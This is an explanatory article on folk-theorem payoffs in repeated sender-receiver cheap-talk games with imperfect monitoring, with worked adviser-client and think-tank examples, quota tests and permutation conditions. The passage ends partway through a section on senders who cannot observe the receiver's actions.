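# Folk theorem payoffs in repeated sender-receiver games with imperfect monitoring

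## What is a repeated sender-receiver game, and who observes what?

A repeated sender-receiver game is a game-theoretic model of advice. In each round, the sender knows a new fact that matters for a decision and sends a message to the receiver, who must make the decision without knowing the fact. Economists use the model to study financial advisers and their clients, doctors and their patients, and referees who judge one project after another. When the two players' interests partly conflict, the sender has a reason to distort the truth and the receiver has a reason to doubt the message. The central results, called *folk theorems*, describe which average payoffs the players can still sustain over a long relationship. These results depend heavily on what each player can observe of the other's conduct.

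### A single round

An adviser and a client meet every month to discuss a new investment project. The project is good or bad with equal probability, regardless of last month's project, and only the adviser knows which. She makes a recommendation, and he invests or stays out. The payoffs below (the adviser's first, the client's second) are adapted from an example in Renault, Solan and Vieille's *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (2012).

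| | Client invests | Client stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Project is good | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Project is bad | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1 |

The adviser earns a commission whenever the client invests, so she would like him to invest whether the project is good or bad. If he doesn't invest, she would rather he missed a bad project than a good one.

Game theorists call one such month the *stage game*. The *state* (here, good or bad) is ω, the *prior* (the probabilities both players attach to the states before any message) is μ, the sender's message is m, and the receiver's action is a. The sender's payoff is u_S(ω, a) and the receiver's is u_R(ω, a). The message is *cheap talk*, meaning that it enters neither payoff, binds nobody, and the receiver cannot verify it when it arrives. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, distinguishes cheap talk from related models. Under delegation, the receiver commits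 in advance to a rule for responding to messages, while under Bayesian persuasion the sender commits to a rule for sending them. With verifiable information, the state limits which messages the sender can send, so some lies are impossible.

An *equilibrium* is a pair of plans from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. The investment game has no other kind when it is played for a single month. If one message made the client more likely to invest, the adviser would send it for good and bad projects alike, and he would learn nothing from it. So he acts on the prior. Investing brings him (2 + 0)/2 = 1 on average and staying out brings 0.5, so he invests every time, and the adviser gets 2.

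That 1 is his *babbling payoff*, written v_R:

v_R = max over a of Σ μ(ω) u_R(ω, a), summing over the states ω.

He can always secure his babbling payoff of 1 by ignoring her. If she told the truth and he followed her advice, he would average 1.5 a month, half a point more than under babbling, and she would average 1.75, a quarter of a point less.

### Many rounds

Repetition requires some way of comparing payoffs at different dates. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of next period's payoff relative to today's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff next month counts nine tenths as much as the same payoff now. A player i, who is either S or R, then values a whole relationship at the expected value of

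(1 − δ) × [u_i(ω₁, a₁) + δ u_i(ω₂, a₂) + δ² u_i(ω₃, a₃) + …].

The factor 1 − δ turns the sum into a weighted average, which puts payoffs in the repeated game on the same scale as payoffs in the stage game (Manea 2016, *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*). For example, a client who gets 1.5 every month has a long-run payoff of 1.5. Players with δ near 1 are called *patient*.

Papers in this field use two standards of equilibrium, and some apparent contradictions between their results arise from this difference. In an *exact equilibrium*, no player can gain by deviating at a given δ. The usual version is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires each player's choice to be optimal after every possible history, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. A *uniform equilibrium* allows small gains from deviating, but the same strategies must work for all sufficiently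 patient players. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) defines a pair of payoffs as a uniform equilibrium payoff if, for any ε above zero, there is one pair of strategies that, for every δ above some threshold, brings the players within ε of those payoffs and leaves neither able to gain more than ε by deviating.

Neither uniform equilibrium nor perfect Bayesian equilibrium implies the other. The slack in uniform equilibrium matters when a client must occasionally act slightly against his own interest, such as by staying out of a project he believes is good because the adviser has already called too many projects good. If nobody observes his choice, an exact perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules this out, but a uniform equilibrium permits it as long as it happens rarely.

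### The ordinary folk theorem

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. In its ordinary form, it concerns games in which the players have no private information and see everything the others have done. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the standard version for players who discount the future. Roughly, any feasible and individually rational payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

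*Feasible* payoffs are those that some pattern of play would produce on average. In the investment game there are four simple patterns:

- the client always invests, which gives (2, 1);
- he never invests, which gives (1.25, 0.5);
- he invests in exactly the good projects, which gives (1.75, 1.5);
- he invests in exactly the bad ones, which gives (1.5, 0).

Mixing these patterns over time yields every weighted average of the four pairs, and nothing else is feasible.

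A payoff is *individually rational* if it is at least the player's *minmax*, the lowest payoff the opponent can force on a player who anticipates what the opponent will do. The client's minmax is his babbling payoff of 1, because the worst the adviser can do to him is withhold all information. The adviser's minmax is 1.25, her payoff if the client never invests. The payoff pairs that meet both requirements form a triangle with corners at (1.5, 1), (2, 1) and (1.75, 1.5).

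The threat of a worse future keeps play at a point inside such a triangle. Suppose the adviser always reports honestly. In return, the client invests in every good project, and in a bad one whenever a coin that both can see lands heads. The adviser averages 1.875 and the client averages 1.25. But each time the coin lands heads on a bad project, the client is tempted to stay out, which would earn him 1 that month instead of 0. If the adviser sees him stay out, she can respond by never giving useful advice again, and from then on he gets only 1 a month.

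In general, let g be the gain from cheating today, V the average payoff if cooperation continues and W the average payoff under punishment. Cheating does not pay when

(1 − δ) g ≤ δ (V − W).

The left side is the gain from one period, weighted by that period's share of the average payoff, and the right side is the loss in every later period. For the client, g = 1, V = 1.25 and W = 1, so the condition becomes 1 − δ ≤ 0.25 δ, or δ ≥ 0.8. As δ approaches 1, the left side goes to zero but the right side does not, so patient players can sustain almost any payoffs that leave each of them strictly above the punishment level. The players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Babbling meets this requirement because it is an equilibrium of the stage game, so neither player gains by deviating from it.

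### Why the theorem does not carry over directly

This argument assumed that the adviser was honest, but the same threat does not keep her honest. When the project is bad and the coin lands tails, she can call the project good and get 2 instead of 1.5. The client hears "good" about half the time anyway, so he sees no deviation to punish. Babbling would not punish her anyway, because it gives her 2, which is more than she gets from cooperating. He could hurt her by refusing every investment, but that would leave him with 0.5, half of what he can guarantee himself by ignoring her.

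The adviser's strategy is a rule connecting states to messages, but the client sees only the messages. He can count them, and if she has called nine of the last ten projects good, he has grounds for suspicion. Quota tests build on that idea. But if she calls one bad project good and later calls one good project bad, the totals are the same as if she had been honest, so counting can't detect the swap. If the adviser is otherwise honest and the client obedient, the swap gains her 0.5 and loses her 1, so she has no reason to make it. With other payoffs the swap could be profitable, and then no count of messages would keep her honest. Payoffs for the sender therefore have to satisfy a truth-telling condition that has no counterpart in the ordinary folk theorem. Renault and colleagues worked out its exact form for a sender who sees every action.

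Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces the problem to work by Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns in the 1960s on repeated games in which one player learns the state at the start and the state never changes. They already knew that, without private information, the equilibrium payoffs of an infinitely repeated game with no discounting are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. With one informed player, equilibrium payoffs must meet further constraints. If the informed player sends two different signals in the same state, each with positive probability, both must give the same expected payoff, or that player would send only the better one. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns also found games that, for some priors, have no equilibrium in which the informed player keeps the information entirely hidden.

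In most of the models considered here, the state changes over time. Either each period brings an independent draw, or the state follows a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the odds for the next state depend only on the current one. Information given today then gradually loses its value, and across many periods the frequencies of truthful messages should match the known frequencies of the states. The receiver can check for this match by counting messages, a check that is unavailable if the state is fixed.

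### Who sees what

Three separate questions about observation run through this literature, and it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another.

*Does the sender see the receiver's actions?* An adviser who sees every decision her client makes can withdraw her advice after a breach. If she sees none of his decisions, she can't respond this way, and a client who knows this will do what looks best to him each month.

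*Does the receiver later learn the true states?* The answer affects the adviser's temptation to mislead the client. A client who finds out that a recommended project was bad can hold that recommendation against her, without relying on counts of her recommendations. Payoffs can also reveal the state. In the investment example, the client's return would reveal it at once, since investing brings 2 in a good project and 0 in a bad one. A model without feedback on states therefore has to assume that the client does not observe his returns, at least not in time to use them. Renault and colleagues make that assumption explicitly. Jain also assumes that the adviser does not observe her own payoff, because her commission would reveal whether the client had invested.

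Signals about actions and states can be exact or noisy, and public or private. A noisy signal sometimes suggests cheating where there was none, so players who act on it will sometimes punish the innocent. If the signal is public, both players at least know when a punishment is due, but if it is private, the client may be unable to tell whether the adviser has gone quiet to punish him or for some other reason. Noise doesn't necessarily rule out a folk theorem. For ordinary repeated games, Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved one with noisy public signals, provided the signals let the players tell one person's deviation from another's.

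Most models assume one particular arrangement of who observes what. In the model of Renault and colleagues, the sender observes the actions perfectly and the receiver never observes the states. In *Goodwill in communication*, Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) assume, as Jain does, that the sender doesn't observe the actions and the receiver doesn't observe the states. In *Persuasion for the long run*, Best and Quigley (2024) study a long-lived sender who faces a succession of receivers, each of whom acts once after consulting a record of the sender's past accuracy. In an earlier version, *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (2016), a noisy signal of the sender's information arrives at the end of every period.

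In Fonseca's *Keeping Experts Honest* (2023), an expert advises a funding agency on each project after seeing only an imperfect signal of its quality, and the agency learns the quality after making its decision. An honest expert can therefore be wrong, which is a different kind of noise from imperfect observation of the other player's actions. Fonseca treats the setting of Kivinen and Kuzmics's *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) as the most similar. That paper studies which agreements survive if the players can renegotiate after a breach.

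| Model | Sender sees actions? | Receiver later learns states? | Signals | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Yes | No | Exact, public | State follows a Markov chain |
| Kuvalekar and colleagues | No | No | None | Independent states; exact equilibrium |
| Jain | No | No | None | State follows a Markov chain; uniform equilibrium |
| Kivinen and Kuzmics | Yes | Yes | Exact, public | Independent states; players may renegotiate |
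| Fonseca | Yes | Yes | Exact, public | Sender's own information is noisy; receiver commits to a rule |
| Best and Quigley | Makes no difference | Yes, through a record | Full or summarised | Each receiver acts once |
| *Persuasion for the Long-Run* | Makes no difference | Partly | Noisy | Each receiver acts once |

Whether the sender observes the actions makes no difference in the last two rows, because a receiver who acts only once has no future advice to lose. None of these models has a sender who observes the actions with noise, a case Jain lists among the open questions.

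### The commitment payoff

Theorists judge how much repetition helps the sender by comparing her long-run payoff with her *commitment payoff*, the most she could earn under Bayesian persuasion, where she can bind herself in advance to a rule for sending messages. The investment game doesn't illustrate this comparison well, because the client already invests on the prior, which gives the adviser her maximum payoff of 2. Wolitzky works through a better example, which Jain presents as a think tank advising a lawmaker.

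One of two reforms is good, each with probability one half, and only the think tank knows which. Regardless of which is good, the think tank earns 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 if he adopts reform 1 and 0 if he adopts neither. He adopts a reform only if he is at least three quarters sure that it is good. Suppose the think tank could bind itself to recommend reform 2 whenever reform 2 is good, and also one third of the time when reform 1 is good. It would then recommend reform 2 with probability 2/3, and the lawmaker would follow that recommendation because it would be correct exactly three quarters of the time. The think tank would earn (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 1) = 5/3 on average.

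Without commitment, the think tank would not follow the scheme, because once it knows that reform 1 is good, it would do better to recommend reform 2 every time. In a one-shot equilibrium, all the messages it uses must give it the same expected payoff, and the most it can get is 1.

In general, let û_S(p) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief p about the state and takes his best action, with ties going her way. The commitment payoff is

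Cav û_S(μ),

where Cav û_S is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below û_S. The formula reflects a constraint on what messages can do. They can move the receiver's belief up or down, but the beliefs they produce must average out to the prior, so the sender is choosing the best weighted average of points on û_S whose beliefs average to μ.

Jain shows that a sender who never sees the receiver's actions cannot earn more than the commitment payoff in the repeated game either. Whether she can earn that much depends on the equilibrium concept. For a think tank with these preferences, Kuvalekar and colleagues' analysis of exact equilibrium implies a payoff of 1 however long the relationship lasts, while Jain's analysis of uniform equilibrium shows that the think tank can earn the commitment payoff of 5/3.

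## Which payoffs can be sustained when the sender sees every action?

Renault and colleagues worked out which payoffs the threat of withdrawing advice can sustain when the sender sees every action and the receiver never learns whether a message was true. Very patient players can sustain a pair of payoffs if the receiver gets at least his babbling payoff and the sender cannot gain by permuting her reports, for example by saying "good" in bad states and "bad" in good ones.

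### The two conditions

In their model, the state follows a Markov chain with finitely many states. The chain can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle, so it visits each state ω with a long-run frequency μ(ω) that does not depend on where it began. The first state is drawn from μ, so a receiver who has heard nothing has μ as the prior in every period. Messages and actions are public, and neither player observes payoffs. There are at least as many messages as states, so the sender can report each state with its own message.

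A *response rule* y gives the receiver's action, or a lottery over actions, after each report. If the sender is honest and he follows y, player i averages Σ μ(ω) u_i(ω, y(ω)). Some response rule produces every feasible pair of payoffs, so the problem is to find the rules that the players can sustain. The receiver's condition is

Σ μ(ω) u_R(ω, y(ω)) ≥ v_R.

The sender's condition comes from the lies that counting cannot detect. With two states these are swaps, in which each false "good" is matched by a false "bad", even if good projects are much rarer than bad ones. With three or more states, the lies can also run in a cycle: she reports ω₁ in ω₀, ω₂ in ω₁ and ω₀ in ω₂, each equally often. Every way of lying that leaves the totals intact breaks down into swaps and cycles of this kind. Renault and colleagues prove that she can't gain from any of them if and only if

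Σ u_S(ω, y(ω)) ≥ Σ u_S(ω, y(φ(ω))) for every permutation φ of the states,

where a permutation reassigns the states one to one. The sums carry no weights, because the lies in a cycle are equally frequent however common the states are.

In the investment game, let the client invest with probability p after hearing "good" and q after hearing "bad". The adviser's permutation inequality is (1 + p) + (1.5 + 0.5q) ≥ (1 + q) + (1.5 + 0.5p), which holds whenever p ≥ q. The client gets at least 1 only if q ≤ 2p − 1, which implies q ≤ p because p ≤ 1. So the inequality excludes none of these payoffs, and the limit set is the whole triangle of feasible and individually rational payoffs. In most of these equilibria the adviser does worse than under babbling.

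Renault and colleagues' first theorem is that every payoff pair meeting both conditions is a limit of exact equilibrium payoffs as δ approaches 1, provided that the players see a public random number after each report and at least one response rule meets both conditions strictly. Under such a rule, the sender loses from every permutation of her reports and the receiver gets more than v_R. The requirement that such a rule exist is called the *non-emptiness condition*, and it serves the same purpose as the "non-empty interior" assumptions in ordinary folk theorems. Conversely, the second theorem shows that for a certain class of Markov chains, no equilibrium at any δ gives payoffs that violate either condition.

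### Where quotas come from

The idea of rationing reports comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead people with private information to good collective decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, considered a group that faces many independent copies of the same decision. In one of their examples, two people vote on a proposal, and each may favour or oppose it, weakly or strongly, with all four possibilities equally likely. If the rule gives more weight to strong feelings, everyone will claim to have them. But suppose there are many such votes, and each person must claim each of the four attitudes in exactly a quarter of them. Claiming a strong feeling on one vote then leaves fewer such claims for the others, so people save them for the votes they care about most.

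Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked decisions grows, the share of decisions distorted by lying goes to zero. Their result covers any target rule that is efficient *ex ante*, meaning no other rule would raise one person's expected payoff without lowering someone else's. Efficiency serves the same purpose as the permutation inequality in the sender-receiver game, because a rule would not be efficient if a person could gain by reshuffling their reports while the others' reports followed the same odds as before. Jackson and Sonnenschein credit an early version of the idea to Robert Townsend, who showed in 1982 that two people can share risk almost efficiently if there is a limit on how often one of them may claim a bad year.

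Quotas force some lies because the true frequencies rarely match the quotas exactly. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) gives a counterexample to Jackson and Sonnenschein's claim that people would tell as few lies as the quotas allow. Suppose someone whose true types in three decisions are A, A and B must report A, B and C once each. Reporting C in place of one of the As takes only one lie. But if the outcome that follows a report of C is terrible for type A, it is better to report A, B and C in that order, which takes two lies. The corrected bound is the minimum number of lies multiplied by one less than the number of types. The share of lies still goes to zero as the number of decisions grows, so the theorem still holds.

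Quotas are harder to use in a repeated sender-receiver game than in Jackson and Sonnenschein's setting, for two reasons. The receiver can't commit to applying them, as a mechanism designer can, so he will apply them only if that is in his interest. The sender also usually learns the states one at a time, whereas people in Jackson and Sonnenschein's setting know their preferences on all the decisions before they report.

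### How the equilibrium works

Renault and colleagues introduce their construction with a game in which the sender gets c, a number between 1 and 2, when the receiver stays out of a bad project. The investment game is the case c = 1.5. If the sender advises honestly and the receiver follows the advice, the sender gets (2 + c)/2 and the receiver gets 3/2.

A simple two-month scheme already improves on babbling for the client. In odd months the adviser reports honestly and the client follows her advice. In even months she sends a fixed message, and he takes whichever action he did not take the month before. He therefore invests exactly once every two months, whatever she reports. If he ever breaks the pattern, both babble for good. Suppose the project in an odd month is bad. Calling it good brings her 2 instead of c, but the next month he stays out and she gets (1 + c)/2 instead of 2. She prefers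 honesty if

δ ≥ (4 − 2c)/(3 − c),

which comes to 2/3 in the investment game. The client has a temptation too. In the month after a good project he must stay out without any information, although investing would bring him half a point more. He is willing to do so only if δ is at least √3 − 1, or about 0.73, a condition missing from the paper. Very patient players average about 1.69 (the adviser) and 1.13 (the client) in this way, well short of the 1.75 and 1.5 they would get from honest advice every month, because half of the months go to settling accounts.

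Longer blocks waste less, so the general construction divides play into blocks of N periods. The players disregard reports from earlier blocks. Within a block, each state ω has a quota of about Nμ(ω) reports. The receiver applies y to the sender's reports until she names a state whose quota has run out. From then until the end of the block, he ignores her and applies y to *fictitious reports*, a sequence that fills the remaining quotas exactly. The sequence depends only on what she has already reported, so she can work it out and check that he is following it.

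This rule is a *quota test*. Whatever the sender reports, the quotas fix how often each response y(ω) occurs, and she can influence only the states in which it occurs. If she is honest, the law of large numbers keeps the reports close to the quotas for most of the block. In the investment game, with quotas of 50 "good" and 50 "bad" reports in 100 months, the client ignores an honest adviser in about 7 months on average. With 10,000-month blocks, he ignores her in about 79 months on average.

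The sender plays a best reply to this rule, and that reply need not be perfectly honest. Near the end of a block, she may know that a quota is about to run out. She may also prefer to collect commissions early, since she discounts the future. If she calls a bad project good in the first of 100 months and makes up for it in the last, she gains 0.5 immediately and later loses 1, weighted by δ⁹⁹. The lie is profitable unless δ is above about 0.993. Renault and colleagues therefore fix the block length first and then let δ approach 1, so the timing of a commission within a block hardly matters.

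They show that any best reply must then be honest most of the time. Suppose the adviser calls bad projects good in a share x of months. With the totals fixed, she must also call good projects bad in a share x of months. She gains 0.5x and loses x, so she averages 1.75 − 0.5x. Honesty would give her nearly 1.75, and a best reply gives at least as much as honesty, so x must be close to zero. In general, her loss is at least a positive constant times the share of lies. The constant is positive only when the permutation inequality is strict, which is why the theorem needs the non-emptiness condition. If the target rule meets the inequality only with equality, the players mix in a little of a rule that meets it strictly.

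Whenever y calls for a lottery, the public random number determines which action the receiver must take, so the sender can recognise any deviation at once. Without that number, the receiver could choose his favourite action more often than the lottery prescribes and attribute this to chance. If he deviates, both players babble for ever. He may know a good deal about the current state at that point, but this information loses its value as the state changes. A patient receiver therefore gets a payoff above v_R if he complies and one very close to v_R if he deviates.

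The non-emptiness condition can fail in games that seem unproblematic. In another of the paper's examples, the payoffs (3/4, 1) meet both conditions, yet every equilibrium gives (1, 1). The receiver has one action that is best or tied for best in both states, so information cannot raise his payoff above 1. To get 1, he must take this action whenever the state is R. Some message must therefore lead to it in every period, and the sender, who also likes this action, always sends that message. Renault and colleagues show that if some rule that responds to the reports meets both conditions, a small change in payoffs is enough to make the non-emptiness condition hold. If no such rule exists, all equilibria give babbling payoffs, and the same is true of every game with nearly the same payoffs, at least for the class of chains in the second theorem.

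### Would a cleverer test help the receiver?

With independent states, the receiver cannot widen the set of equilibrium payoffs by going beyond counting reports and checking runs of identical reports, pairs of successive reports or any other pattern. Suppose that in some equilibrium the sender would gain by swapping two equally likely states. In each period, she can pretend that one has occurred when the other has, and send the message that her equilibrium strategy prescribes for the pretended state. The pretended states have the same distribution as the real ones, so the receiver cannot detect the swap with any test of her messages. An equilibrium must make this deviation unprofitable, which gives the permutation inequality.

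When the state is persistent, her pretended states must also move from period to period as real ones would, and she has to invent them without knowing the future. Renault and colleagues show that she can do so if the chain meets *Assumption A*: for each state ω′ there is a number α(ω′) such that

p(ω′ | ω) = α(ω′) for every ω ≠ ω′,

where p(ω′ | ω) is the probability of moving from ω to ω′. The chance of moving to a given new state then does not depend on which state the chain leaves. Independent states qualify, as does any chain with two states. So does a state that stays put until a random shock, after which chance picks a new state from μ. Jain, who calls a nearly identical condition "pseudo-renewal", also adapts the quota test to a sender who sees no actions.

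Under Assumption A, the limit set depends on the chain only through μ. A state that lasts for years on average gives the same set as one that changes every month, if their long-run frequencies are equal. The set is also the same whether or not the sender learns future states in advance. However, a state that never changes generally gives a different set.

Without Assumption A, a test that does more than count reports can help. Renault and colleagues place five states, numbered 0 to 4, on a circle. Each period the state moves one step clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. The receiver guesses the state, and both players get 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong, except that the sender gets c > 1 when he guesses 1 in state 0 or 0 in state 1. If he only counts reports, she swaps her reports of 0 and 1, so the payoffs (1, 1) fail the permutation inequality.

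Suppose instead that the receiver checks that each report is one step from the last, and that both players babble forever after an impossible step. A sender who begins by reporting 1 in state 0 gains c − 1. With probability 1/2 the state then moves to 1, and she can gain c − 1 again by reporting 0. Otherwise it moves to 4, where an honest report would be an impossible step from 1, and every permitted report gives her 0. She can keep swapping reports of 0 and 1 for two periods on average, and she loses at least 1 when the swapping ends. Swapping therefore leaves her worse off if 2(c − 1) < 1, that is, if c < 3/2. Patient players can then sustain (1, 1), which lies outside the set described by the two conditions.

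Hörner, Mu and Vieille (2026) show in *Keeping your story straight* that even counting pairs of successive reports is not enough of a check in general. In 2018 slides of the same title, they state that counting single reports is enough if and only if the chain meets Assumption A, and almost no chain with three or more states meets it. In one of their three-state chains, a sender can lie in three quarters of all periods and still make each report as often as an honest sender would, although counting pairs would expose her. She can lie in half of all periods and match the honest frequencies of pairs too, but not those of triples. Some lies that pass a test would not benefit her, however, and in that chain counting pairs makes honesty her best policy whenever any test does.

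The exact characterisation therefore holds for independent states, two-state chains and states that change through random shocks. For other chains, the two conditions are still sufficient if the non-emptiness condition holds, but they may leave out payoffs that the receiver could sustain by monitoring more closely.

### A three-state game

In the investment game the permutation inequality excluded nothing. It matters more in a three-state game that Renault and colleagues use to illustrate their theorems. The state changes every period, and the other two states are equally likely to come next. Each state therefore has a long-run frequency of 1/3, and Assumption A holds with every α equal to 1/2. The receiver chooses among L, M and R, with these payoffs (the sender's first):

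| State | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω₀ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| ω₁ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| ω₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The sender and the receiver both want L in ω₀. In ω₁ she wants M and he wants R, and in ω₂ she wants R and he wants M. Without information, he gets an expected payoff of 1/3 from any action, so v_R = 1/3. The extreme feasible payoffs, found by picking one cell from each row and averaging, are (0, 0), (0, 2/3), (1/3, 1), (1, 1/3) and (2/3, 0).

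Write γ_S and γ_R for the players' long-run payoffs. Three inequalities bound the equilibrium set.

- The receiver can ignore all messages, so γ_R ≥ 1/3.
- The two payoffs add up to at most 2 in ω₀ and at most 1 in each of the other states, so γ_S + γ_R ≤ (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3.
- The sender can report ω₂ in ω₁ and ω₁ in ω₂. Her payoffs in ω₁ are the same as his in ω₂, action by action, and her payoffs in ω₂ are the same as his in ω₁. By swapping the two reports, she would therefore get exactly what he gets when she is honest. She has no reason to swap only if γ_S ≥ γ_R.

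Together they enclose a triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3), (2/3, 2/3) and (1, 1/3). A response rule that meets both conditions produces each corner:

| Payoffs | After ω₀ | After ω₁ | After ω₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | L | L | L |
| (2/3, 2/3) | L | M or R, by a fair coin | M or R, by a fair coin |
| (1, 1/3) | L | M | R |

Mixtures of the three rules give every other payoff in the triangle. An equal mixture of the second and third gives (5/6, 1/2) and meets both conditions strictly, so the first theorem applies and the whole triangle is the limit set.

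The ordinary folk theorem would allow a set of payoffs twice as large. The sender's minmax is also 1/3, so the feasible and individually rational payoffs form a triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3), (1/3, 1) and (1, 1/3). The permutation inequality removes the half in which the receiver gets more than the sender. At (1/3, 1), for example, the receiver would take his favourite action in every state. The sender would then swap ω₁ and ω₂ in her reports, which would raise her payoff from 1/3 to 1 without changing the frequencies of her reports.

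At payoffs close to (1, 1/3), the receiver mostly plays M after a report of ω₁, although he knows that R would give him 1 instead of 0. He forgoes the higher payoff only because the sender would see him play R. If he did play R, his knowledge of the state would still help him for a while under the babbling that followed. He could expect 1/2 in each of the next two periods, 3/8 in each of the two after that, and soon hardly more than 1/3.

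### When the sender's payoff ignores the state

Many advisers earn the same commission on a bad investment as on a good one. For them, permuting the reports only reorders the terms of Σ u_S, so the permutation inequality holds only with equality. The non-emptiness condition therefore fails, and the first theorem does not apply. The quota test also fails. An adviser with 50 "good" reports to use in 100 months doesn't care which projects receive them, but she discounts the future, so she wants the commissions soon. She would call the first 50 projects good regardless of quality, and the client would learn nothing from her reports.

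Margaria and Smolin (2017), in *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, use a different construction to prove a folk theorem for senders whose payoffs depend only on actions. Both players can calculate the sender's payoff from the public record, and the receiver can control it without knowing the state. Play alternates between communication and adjustment phases. In a communication phase, the sender reports honestly and the receiver follows the response rule that yields the target payoffs. In the adjustment phase, he ignores her messages and chooses actions that bring her discounted total payoff exactly back to its target. Her messages can't change her total payoff over the two phases, so she has no reason to lie. The receiver follows the scheme because both players would babble forever if he deviated.

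Suppose the adviser earns 1 whenever the client invests and 0 otherwise, and her target average payoff is 1/2. If the client invests in 56 of the 100 months of a communication phase, he then stays out for 12 months, which brings her average back to 56/112 = 1/2 (ignoring discounting). If he invests in only 44, he then invests in all of the next 12. As the players become more patient, the communication phases can grow longer, and by the law of large numbers the adjustments take up a vanishing share of the time.

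In this way patient players can approximate every feasible payoff pair that gives the receiver at least v_R, as long as he would gain something from knowing the state. With the client's payoffs from the investment game, the limit set has corners (1, 1), (1/2, 3/2) and (1/4, 1). At (1/2, 3/2) the client makes the right decision almost every month, although babbling is the only equilibrium of a single round. The theorem also covers several senders. For instance, a planner who must give a resource to one of two regions can learn where it is worth more from representatives who each always want it for their own region.

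Margaria and Smolin's result also covers independent states. They assume a chain that can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle, and independent draws form such a chain. They note that the standard methods of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin would provide another proof for independent states. But in an example with two actions and two possible states, where the state never changes, they show that only babbling payoffs are possible, even if the receiver can commit to a plan in advance.

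The result depends on the sender being exactly indifferent. Suppose bad projects pay the adviser a commission of 1.01 and good ones still pay 1. The permutation inequality now requires the client to invest at least as often after "bad" as after "good" (q ≥ p). He gets at least 1 only if q ≤ 2p − 1, and both conditions hold only if he invests every time. By Renault and colleagues' second theorem, only the babbling payoffs are then possible at any δ, even though swapping the two reports would gain the adviser just 0.005 a month if the client followed her advice. If the extra 0.01 came with good projects instead, the full range of payoffs would remain available. Margaria and Smolin acknowledge that even a slight dependence on the state can shrink the equilibrium set drastically. In practice, an adviser's commission may well vary a little with the quality of what she sells, and the direction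 of that variation would then greatly affect which payoffs can be sustained.

### How patient must the players be?

The first theorem and Margaria and Smolin's theorem both concern the limit as δ approaches 1. Renault and colleagues note that payoffs approach the limit set more slowly when the state is more persistent. They also warn against reading a high δ as frequent meetings, because if the players met more often, the state would change less between meetings and the Markov chain itself would be different.

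*On the value of repetition for communication games* (Meng, 2021) characterises the limit set for independent states, with general preferences and general sets of states and actions. It also analyses how quickly payoffs approach the frontier of that set when δ is close to but below 1.

The quota test converges slowly. In the investment game, the share of a block in which the client ignores an honest adviser falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the block's length, so bringing that share below 1 percent takes blocks of more than 6,000 months. With blocks that long, a lie in the first month that the adviser makes up for in the last would be unprofitable only if δ were above about 0.9999. Shorter blocks require less patience but leave the players further from their target.

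## What can a sender achieve without ever seeing the receiver's actions?

A sender who observes the receiver's actions can make him keep his side of a bargain by threatening to stop giving useful advice if he breaks it. A *blind sender*, who never learns what the receiver did, cannot make that threat. In exact equilibrium, she earns the commitment payoff only if she could already earn it in a single round. In uniform equilibrium, she can recover part or all of the difference between her single-round payoff and the commitment payoff in some games, but none of it in others.

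### An action that leaves no trace

Suppose the receiver has heard this month's message and now holds belief p about the state. His choice affects his payoff this month. It cannot affect the sender's later messages, because she chooses those from the states and her own past messages, and it does not affect the states either. Since he does not observe his payoff, he learns nothing from acting. Whatever he plans to do later, he can do equally well after any action today. The only term that depends on his choice is this month's expected payoff, so he maximises

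Σ p(ω) u_R(ω, a), summing over the states ω.

In an exact equilibrium he therefore plays his best reply to his current belief every month, however patient he is.

Uniform equilibrium relaxes this only slightly. Jain shows that if the receiver can gain at most ε by deviating, the months in which he gives up η or more carry at most ε/η of the total discounted weight. If ε = 0.001, the months in which he gives up 0.1 or more carry at most 1 percent of that weight.

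The same fact limits the sender's payoff. If the receiver holds belief q before a message arrives and then plays his best reply, the sender can earn at most Cav û_S(q) that month, just as in a single round of Bayesian persuasion. When the state is persistent, his belief before the message changes from month to month, but on average it equals μ. Because Cav û_S is concave, its average over these beliefs is at most Cav û_S(μ), the commitment payoff.

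### A school and a used-car seller

*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) compares two senders who would choose the same policy if they could commit to one. A school advises an employer about its graduates, 30 percent of whom have high ability. A dealer advises a buyer about fixed-price used cars, 30 percent of which are high quality. The sender's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Employer hires | Employer doesn't hire | Buyer buys | Buyer doesn't buy |
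|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Low | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The receiver says yes only if he thinks the chance of "high" is at least one half. The sender's best policy under commitment is therefore to pass every high case and 3/7 of the low ones. Then 60 percent of cases pass, and half of those are high, which is just enough for the receiver to accept. The school earns (0.3 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.9 per graduate, and the dealer earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per car.

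In a single round of cheap talk, neither sender persuades anyone. The school wants every graduate hired and the dealer wants every car sold, so each would always send whichever message made acceptance most likely. The school gets 0 and the dealer gets 0.3, the value of keeping the good cars.

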